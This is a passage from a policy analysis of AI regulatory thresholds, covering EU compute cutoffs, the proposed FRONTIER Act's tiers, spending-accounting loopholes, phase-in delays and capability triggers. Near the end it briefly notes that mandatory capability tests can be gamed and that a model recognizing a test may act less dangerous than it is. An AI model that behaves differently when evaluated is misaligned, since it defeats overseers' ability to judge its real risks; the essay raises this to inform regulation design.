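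The threshold therefore comes to cover many models that are no longer among the most advanced, while new models as capable as those it first covered can fall below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted for similar reasons.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a given capability stays equally dangerous, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. But the Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which favors a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, with reviews twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Only two of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's 2025 list would have exceeded that threshold.

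The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 51*, current as of July 27, 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a median of 14 to 16 models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run in the coming years, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly steady. But a rival's announcement could change a developer's status, and Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to move the threshold.

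A rising threshold could also make avoidance more attractive, as indexing might for banks, because a challenger could keep increasing its compute while staying just below the threshold.

### Small mid-caps

The EU has also tried to soften a threshold based on company size. Its usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) requires fewer than 250 employees, and a company that outgrows it can lose several kinds of regulatory help at once. In 2025 the Commission added a category, small mid-caps, for companies that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in revenue or up to €129 million in assets.

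The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, extended some of the Act's help for small firms to this group, including priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The final text appeared on July 24, 2026, and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the extension closes a gap that had left growing companies without support as soon as they passed the small-firm limits.

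The change mostly raises the cutoff rather than removing it. A company with 249 employees can now hire another without losing this help, but one with 749 would lose it by doing the same. The loss is probably easier for a bigger company to bear. It is too soon to tell whether the amendments have changed how companies grow, and the older evidence is thin because the Italian study of bunching left out the €50 million revenue limit for small and medium-sized firms.

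The new category matters little for developers of the largest models. The 10^25 presumption has no exemption for small companies, so a laboratory with 50 employees that offers such a model in the EU has to notify the Commission, just as Google does.

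## Proposed federal duties that rise with developer size

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would sort developers of the largest AI models into three tiers, rather than the two used by California and New York, and would measure size partly by how much a company spends on AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It uses California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and much of the state's definition of catastrophic risk, but replaces the $500 million revenue threshold.

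### The three tiers of the July bill

A developer enters the lowest tier once it begins training a model with more than 10^26 operations. To reach either higher tier, it must also pass a revenue test and a spending test, both covering the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added | When they begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No delay for model reports; the Commerce Department has 180 days to set up incident reporting |
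| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee | One year after enactment or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months | One year after the department licenses the first such organization able to take clients, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |

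Large developers must also send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the duties are cumulative, so a very large developer has to do everything in the table.

The 90 days are the only phase-in for a company that grows into a tier after the law takes effect. A developer that first met both tests for the large tier on June 1, 2028, would need its framework, auditor and registration in place by August 30. If its spending doubled every year, its 36-month total would rise by about 19% over those 90 days. California's delay can last a year. Because the 90 days start when a developer "first qualifies", a company that dropped out of the tier and came back would apparently not get another 90.

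The federal bill also removes most of the gain from shifting a payment, because it repeats its test on the first day of every month. A delay could give a company an extra year in California's lower tier, but only about a month under the federal bill.

The proposed penalties are much higher than California's. A violation of the reporting duties can cost $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation, so a large developer that went a month without publishing its framework would risk about $30 million. These penalties also apply to the lowest tier, unlike California's. If a model above the compute threshold posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on it, whatever the size of its developer.

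Revenue and spending both include those of affiliates. However, the July definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would leave out a parent company that owns the developer directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company near a threshold would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

### Thresholds that can only go up

The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review all the thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise them by regulation but not lower them. Any increase would take at least 180 days to come into force.

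This makes sense for the dollar thresholds as an adjustment for inflation, but it fits the compute threshold less well. The bill requires the official to take account of more efficient algorithms, but for a law aimed at dangerous capabilities, greater efficiency is a reason to lower that threshold. At the eight-month halving time cited earlier, performance that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, and a new developer could reach it without entering even the lowest tier. Only Congress could lower the threshold in response.

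### Where cliffs remain

Three tiers spread the duties over a wider range of sizes than two do, but the duties still jump at each boundary. Within a tier, the listed duties don't grow with the company, so a developer that has spent $1.1 billion needs the same kind of framework and audit as one that has spent $9 billion.

The threshold for the large tier probably matters most to a challenger, because the framework, audit and registration requirements all begin there. Large American banks likewise bunched more clearly at thresholds where new kinds of duties began than at those where existing duties became stricter.

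A lab that already spends enough on AI would enter the large tier when its revenue passed $50 million over three years, or about $16.7 million a year. If compliance costs $10 million a year, as assumed earlier for California, and the margin on additional revenue is 40%, the dominated range is $25 million a year wide. It runs from $16.7 million to $41.7 million a year, or two and a half times the threshold. The yearly audit could make the federal duties more expensive than this. In California the same cost produces a range only 5% as wide as the threshold, because the threshold there is much higher.

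This is a smaller problem than it looks. A lab near that boundary has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so $10 million is at most 3% of its budget, and its investors presumably expect much larger sales. It would hardly turn customers away for years, but it might delay its first product by a few months or take a partner's money as an investment instead of a license fee.

The spending threshold can be a cliff as well. Suppose a developer gains a net 20 cents from each extra dollar of AI spending. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would cancel the gain on $50 million of annual spending, or $150 million over 36 months. If a developer with a steady budget would otherwise spend between $1 billion and $1.15 billion over 36 months, it would do better to stay just under the $1 billion threshold. A developer whose spending doubled every year would pass through that range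 in about ten weeks.

The 20-cent figure is the weak point of this calculation. A well-funded company should keep spending until another dollar brings in barely more than a dollar, and at that point trimming the budget costs it almost nothing. If the figure were five cents, the range would extend to $1.6 billion. A startup that is short of money has little reason to limit its spending, since its next dollar of research may be worth several dollars.

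### Heavy spending and little revenue

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. This approach attaches duties to a company instead of to a particular model. One version covers companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development. The July bill also uses spending, but only in combination with compute and revenue.

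The difference is greatest for a lab with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence in 2025. If such a lab trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent $3 billion, a spending test would cover it, but the July bill would leave it in the lowest tier.

| Developer with a model above 10^26 operations | California and New York | July bill | A $1 billion spending test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
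| $3 billion of AI spending over three years, no revenue | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
| $3 billion of AI spending and $60 million of revenue over three years | Lower tier | Large | Covered |
| $600 million of revenue last year, $500 million of AI spending over three years | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Exempt |
| Retail group with $20 billion of yearly revenue, $300 million of AI spending over three years | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Exempt |

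As in California, such a lab would publish no model reports if it kept its models private, though it would still have to report critical incidents. The Commerce Department could suspend the lab's work, but it would have little information for deciding whether an emergency existed, because the lab would not have sent it a framework, audit or quarterly summary.

An earlier draft applied the revenue test more broadly. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, traces the bill to a wider proposal called the Great American AI Act. That proposal's June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, so a lab without sales would have had no duties as a frontier developer, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum,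 a think tank. The large tier began at $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, Roll Call reported. The July bill moved the $50 million minimum to the large tier and added the spending test.

Removing the revenue minimum would extend the duties to labs without products. This would do little to slow growth, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford a compliance team whether or not it has customers. The stronger reason to keep a minimum is to spare nonprofit or academic projects, but few of those spend $1 billion.

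As the last two rows of the table show, a spending test can exempt a company with high revenue from the heavier duties. A company with $600 million in revenue would avoid them if it trained its model cheaply, perhaps by copying methods the leading developers had paid to discover, though its model might be nearly as capable as theirs.

### Accounting choices that lower the figure

Spending is harder to define than revenue. If a law used the research expense in a company's published accounts, the company could lower that number by buying equipment. A developer that paid $900 million for chips and wrote them off evenly over five years would report $180 million a year, or $540 million over three years. The July bill prevents this by counting money "paid or incurred", whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over time.

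Several other choices would still make a difference:

- **Dividing shared equipment.** Developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and only spending attributable to development, training and similar work counts. If a company spent $2 billion on a cluster and assigned 45% of it to development, $900 million would count. At 55%, the figure would be $1.1 billion. The definition gives no method for the split.
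- **Buying instead of renting.** A purchase made in January 2027 drops out of the 36-month window early in 2030, even if the chips are still running. Rent for the same computing power would keep counting.
- **Letting a partner pay.** A minority investor that doesn't control the developer is not an affiliate. If it supplied computing power free of charge, the developer could argue that it had paid and incurred nothing. If it supplied the power in exchange for shares, the argument would be weaker.

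The regulator would need internal records to check any of this, because AI spending has no standard reporting rules like those for bank assets.

More troubling, the bill counts spending on security and evaluation toward a developer's 36-month total. A developer at $995 million could enter the large tier by hiring $5 million worth of outside safety testers. The EU avoids this problem by leaving safety tests out of its compute count. Congress could exclude this spending too, but companies would then have a reason to label ordinary development work as evaluation, and the two overlap a good deal.

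### The argument over 10^25

A compute threshold with no spending or revenue minimum would reach smaller companies. This possibility was publicly disputed in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and said it reflected proposals it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

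David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected the next day to a threshold of 10^25 operations. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This description of the threshold is Sacks's. Press coverage of the draft focused on when the government could stop a model.

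Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 operations, on its own, would reach well below the leading companies. A training run of that size costs about $14 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. Many startups could raise that much, and the cost should fall as chips improve. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for the foreseeable future, because most AI startups build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. Under the forecast cited earlier for the end of 2028, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about twice as many models as one of 10^26, and some of the additional models would come from developers that the higher threshold already covered.

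The cost to a startup would depend on what the duties required. Bot Mutiny describes periodic evaluations by independent organizations registered with the Commerce Department, which the labs could pay for. If an evaluation cost $1 million, it would add about 7% to the cost of a $14 million training run and less than 1% to the cost of a $140 million run. A spending minimum like the one in the July bill would exempt the developer with the $14 million run but still cover the largest developers.

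Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of certain kinds of harm, on the scale that California's law treats as catastrophic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that by October 20 Anthropic had said it would revise the draft. That promise addressed the advocates' complaint but not Sacks's complaint about startups.

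### The bills as of December 2026

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Trahan has since released a revised version, so the July cutoffs may not be final. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

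The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so a growing developer could cross the states' $500 million revenue threshold and the federal thresholds at different times. Much of the work required by the state and federal rules overlaps, so whichever threshold the developer crossed first would account for most of the compliance cost.

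Two rival proposals appeared in their current form within days of each other. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who have not yet introduced it. It is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties.

The sponsors have described the scope of both proposals without giving numbers. Schiff's release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, refers to frontier labs and frontier models but gives no cutoff in compute, revenue or spending.

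The cutoff would matter more in these bills than in the FRONTIER Act, because crossing it would cost more. MONITOR would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. If a developer expected to earn $40 million a month from a new model, a one-month wait would cost it four times the $10 million annual compliance cost assumed above. A company might well shrink a training run to avoid the delay.

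SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit could cost a covered company far more than paperwork would. An exempt competitor would have a chance to catch up until it reached the threshold. But if rapid progress is the danger, the exemption also leaves a gap in the bill, because it lets smaller developers advance quickly toward the frontier without limits.

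Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay gives no company a reason to stay small, because the start date is the same for all of them. But if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would be about 11 times bigger by the time the rules applied.

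Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

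## One growing AI developer under different threshold designs

Suppose an AI developer that already trains frontier models has $200 million in revenue in year 0 and doubles it every year. A law places additional safety duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This developer passes the threshold in year 2, with $800 million, but the duties may begin much later.

California's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the duties begin in year 3. A law requiring two consecutive years above the threshold, as the SEC has proposed for listed companies, would start them in year 4. A law requiring five consecutive years, as France now does for some labor rules, would start them in year 7. By then the developer would have $25.6 billion of revenue, 51 times the threshold.

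The same rules work very differently for a company that starts at $200 million and grows 15% a year.

| Duties begin | Revenue doubles every year | Revenue grows 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year above the threshold, using a forecast | Year 2, $800 million | Year 7, $532 million |
| After one year above | Year 3, $1.6 billion | Year 8, $612 million |
| After two consecutive years above | Year 4, $3.2 billion | Year 9, $704 million |
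| After five consecutive years above | Year 7, $25.6 billion | Year 12, $1.07 billion |
| After five consecutive years above, or one year above $1 billion | Year 4, $3.2 billion | Year 12, $1.07 billion |

If revenue grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^N during an N-year wait. Over five years, the revenue of the company growing 15% a year doubles, while that of the company doubling each year grows 32-fold. Suppose lawmakers want the duties to begin before any developer exceeds four times the threshold. They could wait eight years if every company grew 15% a year, but only one year if companies doubled their revenue annually.

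The developer's models would also change during the wait. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer that kept pace for two years would use 25 times as much. Silicon Valley Bank grew more slowly than this developer, yet it failed before some stricter requirements applied to it.

The last row of the table adds a ceiling that ends the wait early, like the one for newly listed American companies. It brings the duties forward by three years for the fast-growing developer and changes nothing for the slow-growing one. However, crossing the ceiling triggers all the duties at once, and some listed companies held down their public float to stay below theirs.

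Lawmakers could remove the delay by using forecasts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research last year or plans to do so this year. A similar test based on revenue would start the duties in year 2. Developers' forecasts might be too low, so the law could also start the duties as soon as actual revenue for the year passed $500 million.

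### How little a delay does for growth

A delay slightly weakens the incentive to stay small. A developer that holds its revenue at the threshold R* for a year, instead of letting it reach R, gives up m(R − R*) in profit, where m is its margin on additional revenue. In return it postpones the duties by a year, which saves one year's compliance cost C, but only N years later. If it discounts future money at a rate r, holding back pays only when

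R − R* < C/(m(1 + r)^N).

With the $10 million compliance cost and 40% margin assumed earlier for California, and a 10% discount rate, the dominated range is $25 million wide with no delay, $22.7 million with a one-year delay and $15.5 million with a five-year delay. The five-year delay would narrow the range by 38% but leave a fast-growing developer without the further duties for five years.

Neither company would have held back its growth even without a delay. The fast one's revenue jumps from $400 million to $800 million, and the slow one's ends up $32 million above the threshold, outside even the widest range in which companies would hold back. A delay gives a company time to hire staff and spares one whose revenue rises only briefly, but a year or less would provide most of these benefits. France's five-year wait had no detectable effect on firm sizes by 2022, although that was an early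 test.

### Dividing the cliff into steps

Lawmakers could instead phase in the duties by size. If they divide the cost C into k equal steps, each step creates a dominated range C/(km) wide, so the combined width is still C/m. For example, five steps of $2 million each, placed every $100 million from $500 million to $900 million in revenue, would replace one range of $25 million with five of $5 million.

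About as many developers would therefore have a reason to hold back, though each would give up less revenue. The effects of the smaller steps also add up as a company grows. Suppose a single cliff would stop 20% of growing firms, and each of five smaller steps would stop 4% of the firms that reach it. About 82% of firms would then pass all five steps, compared with 80% that would pass the single cliff.

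Steps reduce the number of firms that hold back only if firms ignore small ones. Suppose it costs a developer an amount a in management time and awkward negotiations to adjust its revenue. It will do so only if it gains more than that, which reduces the combined width of the ranges to

(C − ka)/m.

When *a* is $1 million, a single cliff affects a range of $22.5 million, five steps affect $12.5 million in total, and ten steps affect nothing. This is plausible, since many Pakistani taxpayers didn't react even to fairly large cliffs. But *a* is much lower for a developer that can stay below a step just by delaying an invoice until January.

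The spacing of the steps matters more for safety. Steps $100 million apart would hardly delay the full duties for the fast developer, which would face the duties from all five steps by year 4. With steps at $500 million, $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion, the last duties would arrive in year 7, as late as under the five-year delay. The revenue thresholds for the upper two tiers of the July FRONTIER Act differ by a factor of 100, so a developer whose revenue doubled every year would take more than six years to get from one to the other.

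Lawmakers can avoid this gap by putting the smaller steps below the existing threshold. If the steps began at about $31 million and doubled until they reached $500 million, the full duties would still start in year 3. Smaller developers would bear some of the cost sooner, but only if they had also passed the compute threshold, which few have.

### A gradual charge that left the cliff standing

A charge on only the revenue above the threshold creates a kink. As long as the rate is below the developer's margin, there is no dominated range, where a developer would earn less profit by growing past the threshold. A 2% charge on revenue above $500 million would reach $10 million a year at $1 billion of revenue, and lawmakers could cap it at that amount without creating a cliff.

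Finland's value-added tax shows how this can fail. Until 2004, a firm whose yearly sales exceeded €8,500 owed the tax on all its sales. A relief scheme then made the average tax rate rise gradually from zero. For a firm with €10,000 in sales and no purchases to deduct, the tax owed fell from €2,200 to €250.

*The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* found that the reform made almost no difference to how many firms clustered below the threshold. Before the reform, the surplus of firms there was 3.63 times the number expected in each €100 band of sales. Afterwards it was 3.42 times, a change well within the margin of error. Firms above the threshold still had to file monthly returns and learn the tax rules, which the paper estimates cost about €1,600 a year, or 19% of revenue for a firm with €8,500 in sales. Firms that had already registered voluntarily bore the filing costs on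 both sides of the threshold, and they did not cluster below it.

These were mostly one-owner businesses, whereas a frontier developer can afford an accountant. But even with a graduated fee, developers would face a similar cliff if crossing the threshold also required them to write a complete safety framework and hire people to run it.

### Duties that scale and duties that don't

Fees are the easiest duty to scale, because a regulator can set them as a share of revenue or spending. A regulator can also require audits less often for smaller developers. If an audit costs $3 million, requiring one every three years instead of every year lowers the average annual cost to $1 million. A smaller developer could also file a two-page summary of its risk assessments, while a larger one files the full results.

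Each of these savings leaves the regulator with less information. The developer whose revenue doubles every year would grow eightfold between audits three years apart, and might release several generations of models in that time. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring an audit before any model that uses, say, ten times as much compute as the last one audited.

By contrast, a regulator can't sensibly ask a smaller developer to test a potentially dangerous model for only some of the ways it could cause mass deaths, or to test it a year after release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers must test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before the public can use them. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes much the same work whether its developer has $20 million in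 revenue or $20 billion. A regulator also can't sensibly ask the smaller developer for only partial protection against theft of a dangerous model, because a thief needs only one weak point.

The cost of assessing a model can still depend on whether it shows signs of danger. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, describes full assessments as resource-intensive and suggests that better automated tests could identify concerning models first. A small developer would then pay for a full assessment only if the cheaper test found something worrying.

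### Why the best threshold depends on harm

The usual case for exempting small firms is that compliance costs them more per unit of output than it costs large firms. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* adds that the benefits of regulating a firm generally rise in proportion to its size, so regulating a very small firm may cost more than it is worth. Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) shows that this reasoning is incomplete because firms change how much they produce in response to an exemption, and both regulated and exempt production can do harm.

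In Kaplow's model, each unit of output causes harm hN if the firm is exempt and a smaller harm hR if it is regulated. Regulated firms pay a fixed compliance cost and an additional cost per unit. The regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is, and exempts firms that produce no more than qE. The most efficient firms produce more than qE and comply, somewhat less efficient firms produce exactly qE, and the rest produce less.

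Raising the limit slightly leads some regulated firms to cut their output from qR to qE and become exempt. Each one changes the total harm by

hN × qE − hR × qR.

Suppose a firm cuts its output from 120 units to 100 to qualify for an exemption. If each unit of output does 2 units of harm when regulated and 3 when exempt, total harm rises from 240 to 300. If each exempt unit does 2.2 units of harm instead, the total falls to 220, so a cut that economists normally count as a distortion makes people safer. Raising the exemption threshold also lets firms already at the threshold expand, which increases both their profits and the harm they do.

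Compliance costs don't appear directly in this comparison because the firm on the border earns the same profit either way. What it saves on compliance exactly offsets what it loses by producing less. Compliance costs do affect which firm is on the border, but Kaplow shows that higher costs can move the best exemption up or down. Greater harm from exempt firms favors a lower exemption. However expensive compliance is, the best exemption can be zero if the output of the firms it would keep in business does more harm than it is worth.

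Kaplow also cites two reasons why exempt firms may be especially harmful:

- **Harmful work moves to them.** Research on American air pollution suggests that a shift of production to small, rarely inspected plants made the air worse. The AI equivalent would be a large company paying an exempt startup to train its model.
- **They often can't pay for the damage they cause.** The hypothetical developer, with $200 million of revenue in year 0, probably couldn't cover a $1 billion disaster. Basu and Dixit (2017), in *Too Small to Regulate*, similarly argue that limited liability makes it harder to impose severe enough penalties on many small firms than on a few large ones.

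The model assumes that harm is proportional to output, which fits pollution better than AI. A developer could train a dangerous AI model before it sold anything. If a set of duties costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected benefit equals the cost, whatever the developer's revenue. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can estimate such small changes in probability reliably, but they matter at least as much as compliance costs when choosing a threshold.

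Kaplow's model leaves out competition policy, but competition is one of the main reasons for exempting AI challengers. A challenger that forces the leading developers to cut prices also benefits their customers, and the model leaves out that benefit. A lawmaker could accept Kaplow's argument and still exempt some developers if the gain from competition outweighed the added risk. An exemption is easier to justify for a summary of paperwork than for a test of whether an AI model can help build a weapon.

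### Paying part of the bill

Subsidizing compliance would reduce the cliff without exempting anyone. If the government pays a share s of the compliance cost C, the dominated range shrinks to (1 − s)C/m. Paying half of a $10 million cost would cut the range from $25 million to $12.5 million.

This would be wasted on a developer that already has $1.6 billion in revenue when the duties begin. It would be more useful if the state also lowered the threshold. Suppose the state set the threshold at $100 million, paid $5 million a year toward compliance, and reduced that payment by one cent for each dollar of preceding-year revenue between $500 million and $1 billion. The developer whose revenue doubles every year would have the full duties from year 1, two years earlier than under California's test. It would receive $5 million in each of years 1 and 2 and $2 million in year 3, so the two extra years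 of coverage would cost the public $12 million.

Withdrawing the help gradually avoids the new cliff that would appear if it all stopped at $500 million. Losing one cent per dollar barely affects a developer with a 40% margin.

The government can also make compliance simpler. When Finland eased its VAT paperwork in 2010, the surplus of firms below the threshold fell by 1.35 bands, from 3.42, a far larger drop than the earlier tax cut produced. Finland introduced less frequent returns and a simpler form for tax relief at the same time, so the data can't be used to separate their effects. The distinction matters for AI because a regulator can simplify a form without losing information, but learns less if developers file it less often. A common template accepted by California, New York and the EU would lower compliance costs without reducing what regulators learn.

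### Triggers based on what a model can do

A law could apply the heavier duties once a model shows a dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, whatever the developer's size. Developers' own safety policies already use capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with safety policies, and all those METR had studied in 2024 used such thresholds. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition of frontier AI based on capabilities and update it regularly.

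Such a trigger would give the hypothetical developer no reason to limit its revenue, and could apply to it in year 0. It might also encourage a useful kind of avoidance. Removing dangerous biology from the training data to stay below the threshold would make the developer's model safer, which turning away customers to stay below $500 million would not do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability triggers would create "perverse incentives" for developers to avoid investigating their own models. Suppose a voluntary test would bring a developer a net benefit of $1 million by helping it fix problems and reassure customers. If there is a 20% chance that the result will trigger duties costing $10 million, the expected cost of those duties is $2 million, so the developer does better by not testing.

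*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a similar problem in product safety. In the model, companies that must publish bad test results run fewer tests, because they can no longer keep quiet about what they find. The problem disappears if the government can fully control how much testing companies do, but in practice it rarely can. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

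Mandatory capability tests would have similar gaps. A developer could give the model poor instructions, withhold software tools that would improve its score, or train it to refuse the kinds of questions on the test without removing the underlying knowledge. A model that recognizes a test may also change its behavior in ways that make it look less dangerous, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains. Independent testers with full access to the model could catch some of these problems, but they would cost more.

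Whether a developer is covered also depends on what the threshold measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks, but notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly overall. A trigger based on general ability would miss such a system. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on spending because experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. They still think a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if lawmakers drafted it cautiously.

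A law that mandates testing must still specify who has to test. *Beyond Training* regards training compute as a useful first screen. Every developer above a compute threshold would run standard tests, and only those whose models showed dangerous capabilities would face the heavier duties. Developers could still trim a training run to stay below the threshold, but they would avoid only the cost of the tests and the risk of a bad result. The regulator would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, or dangerous models would eventually fall below it and go untested.
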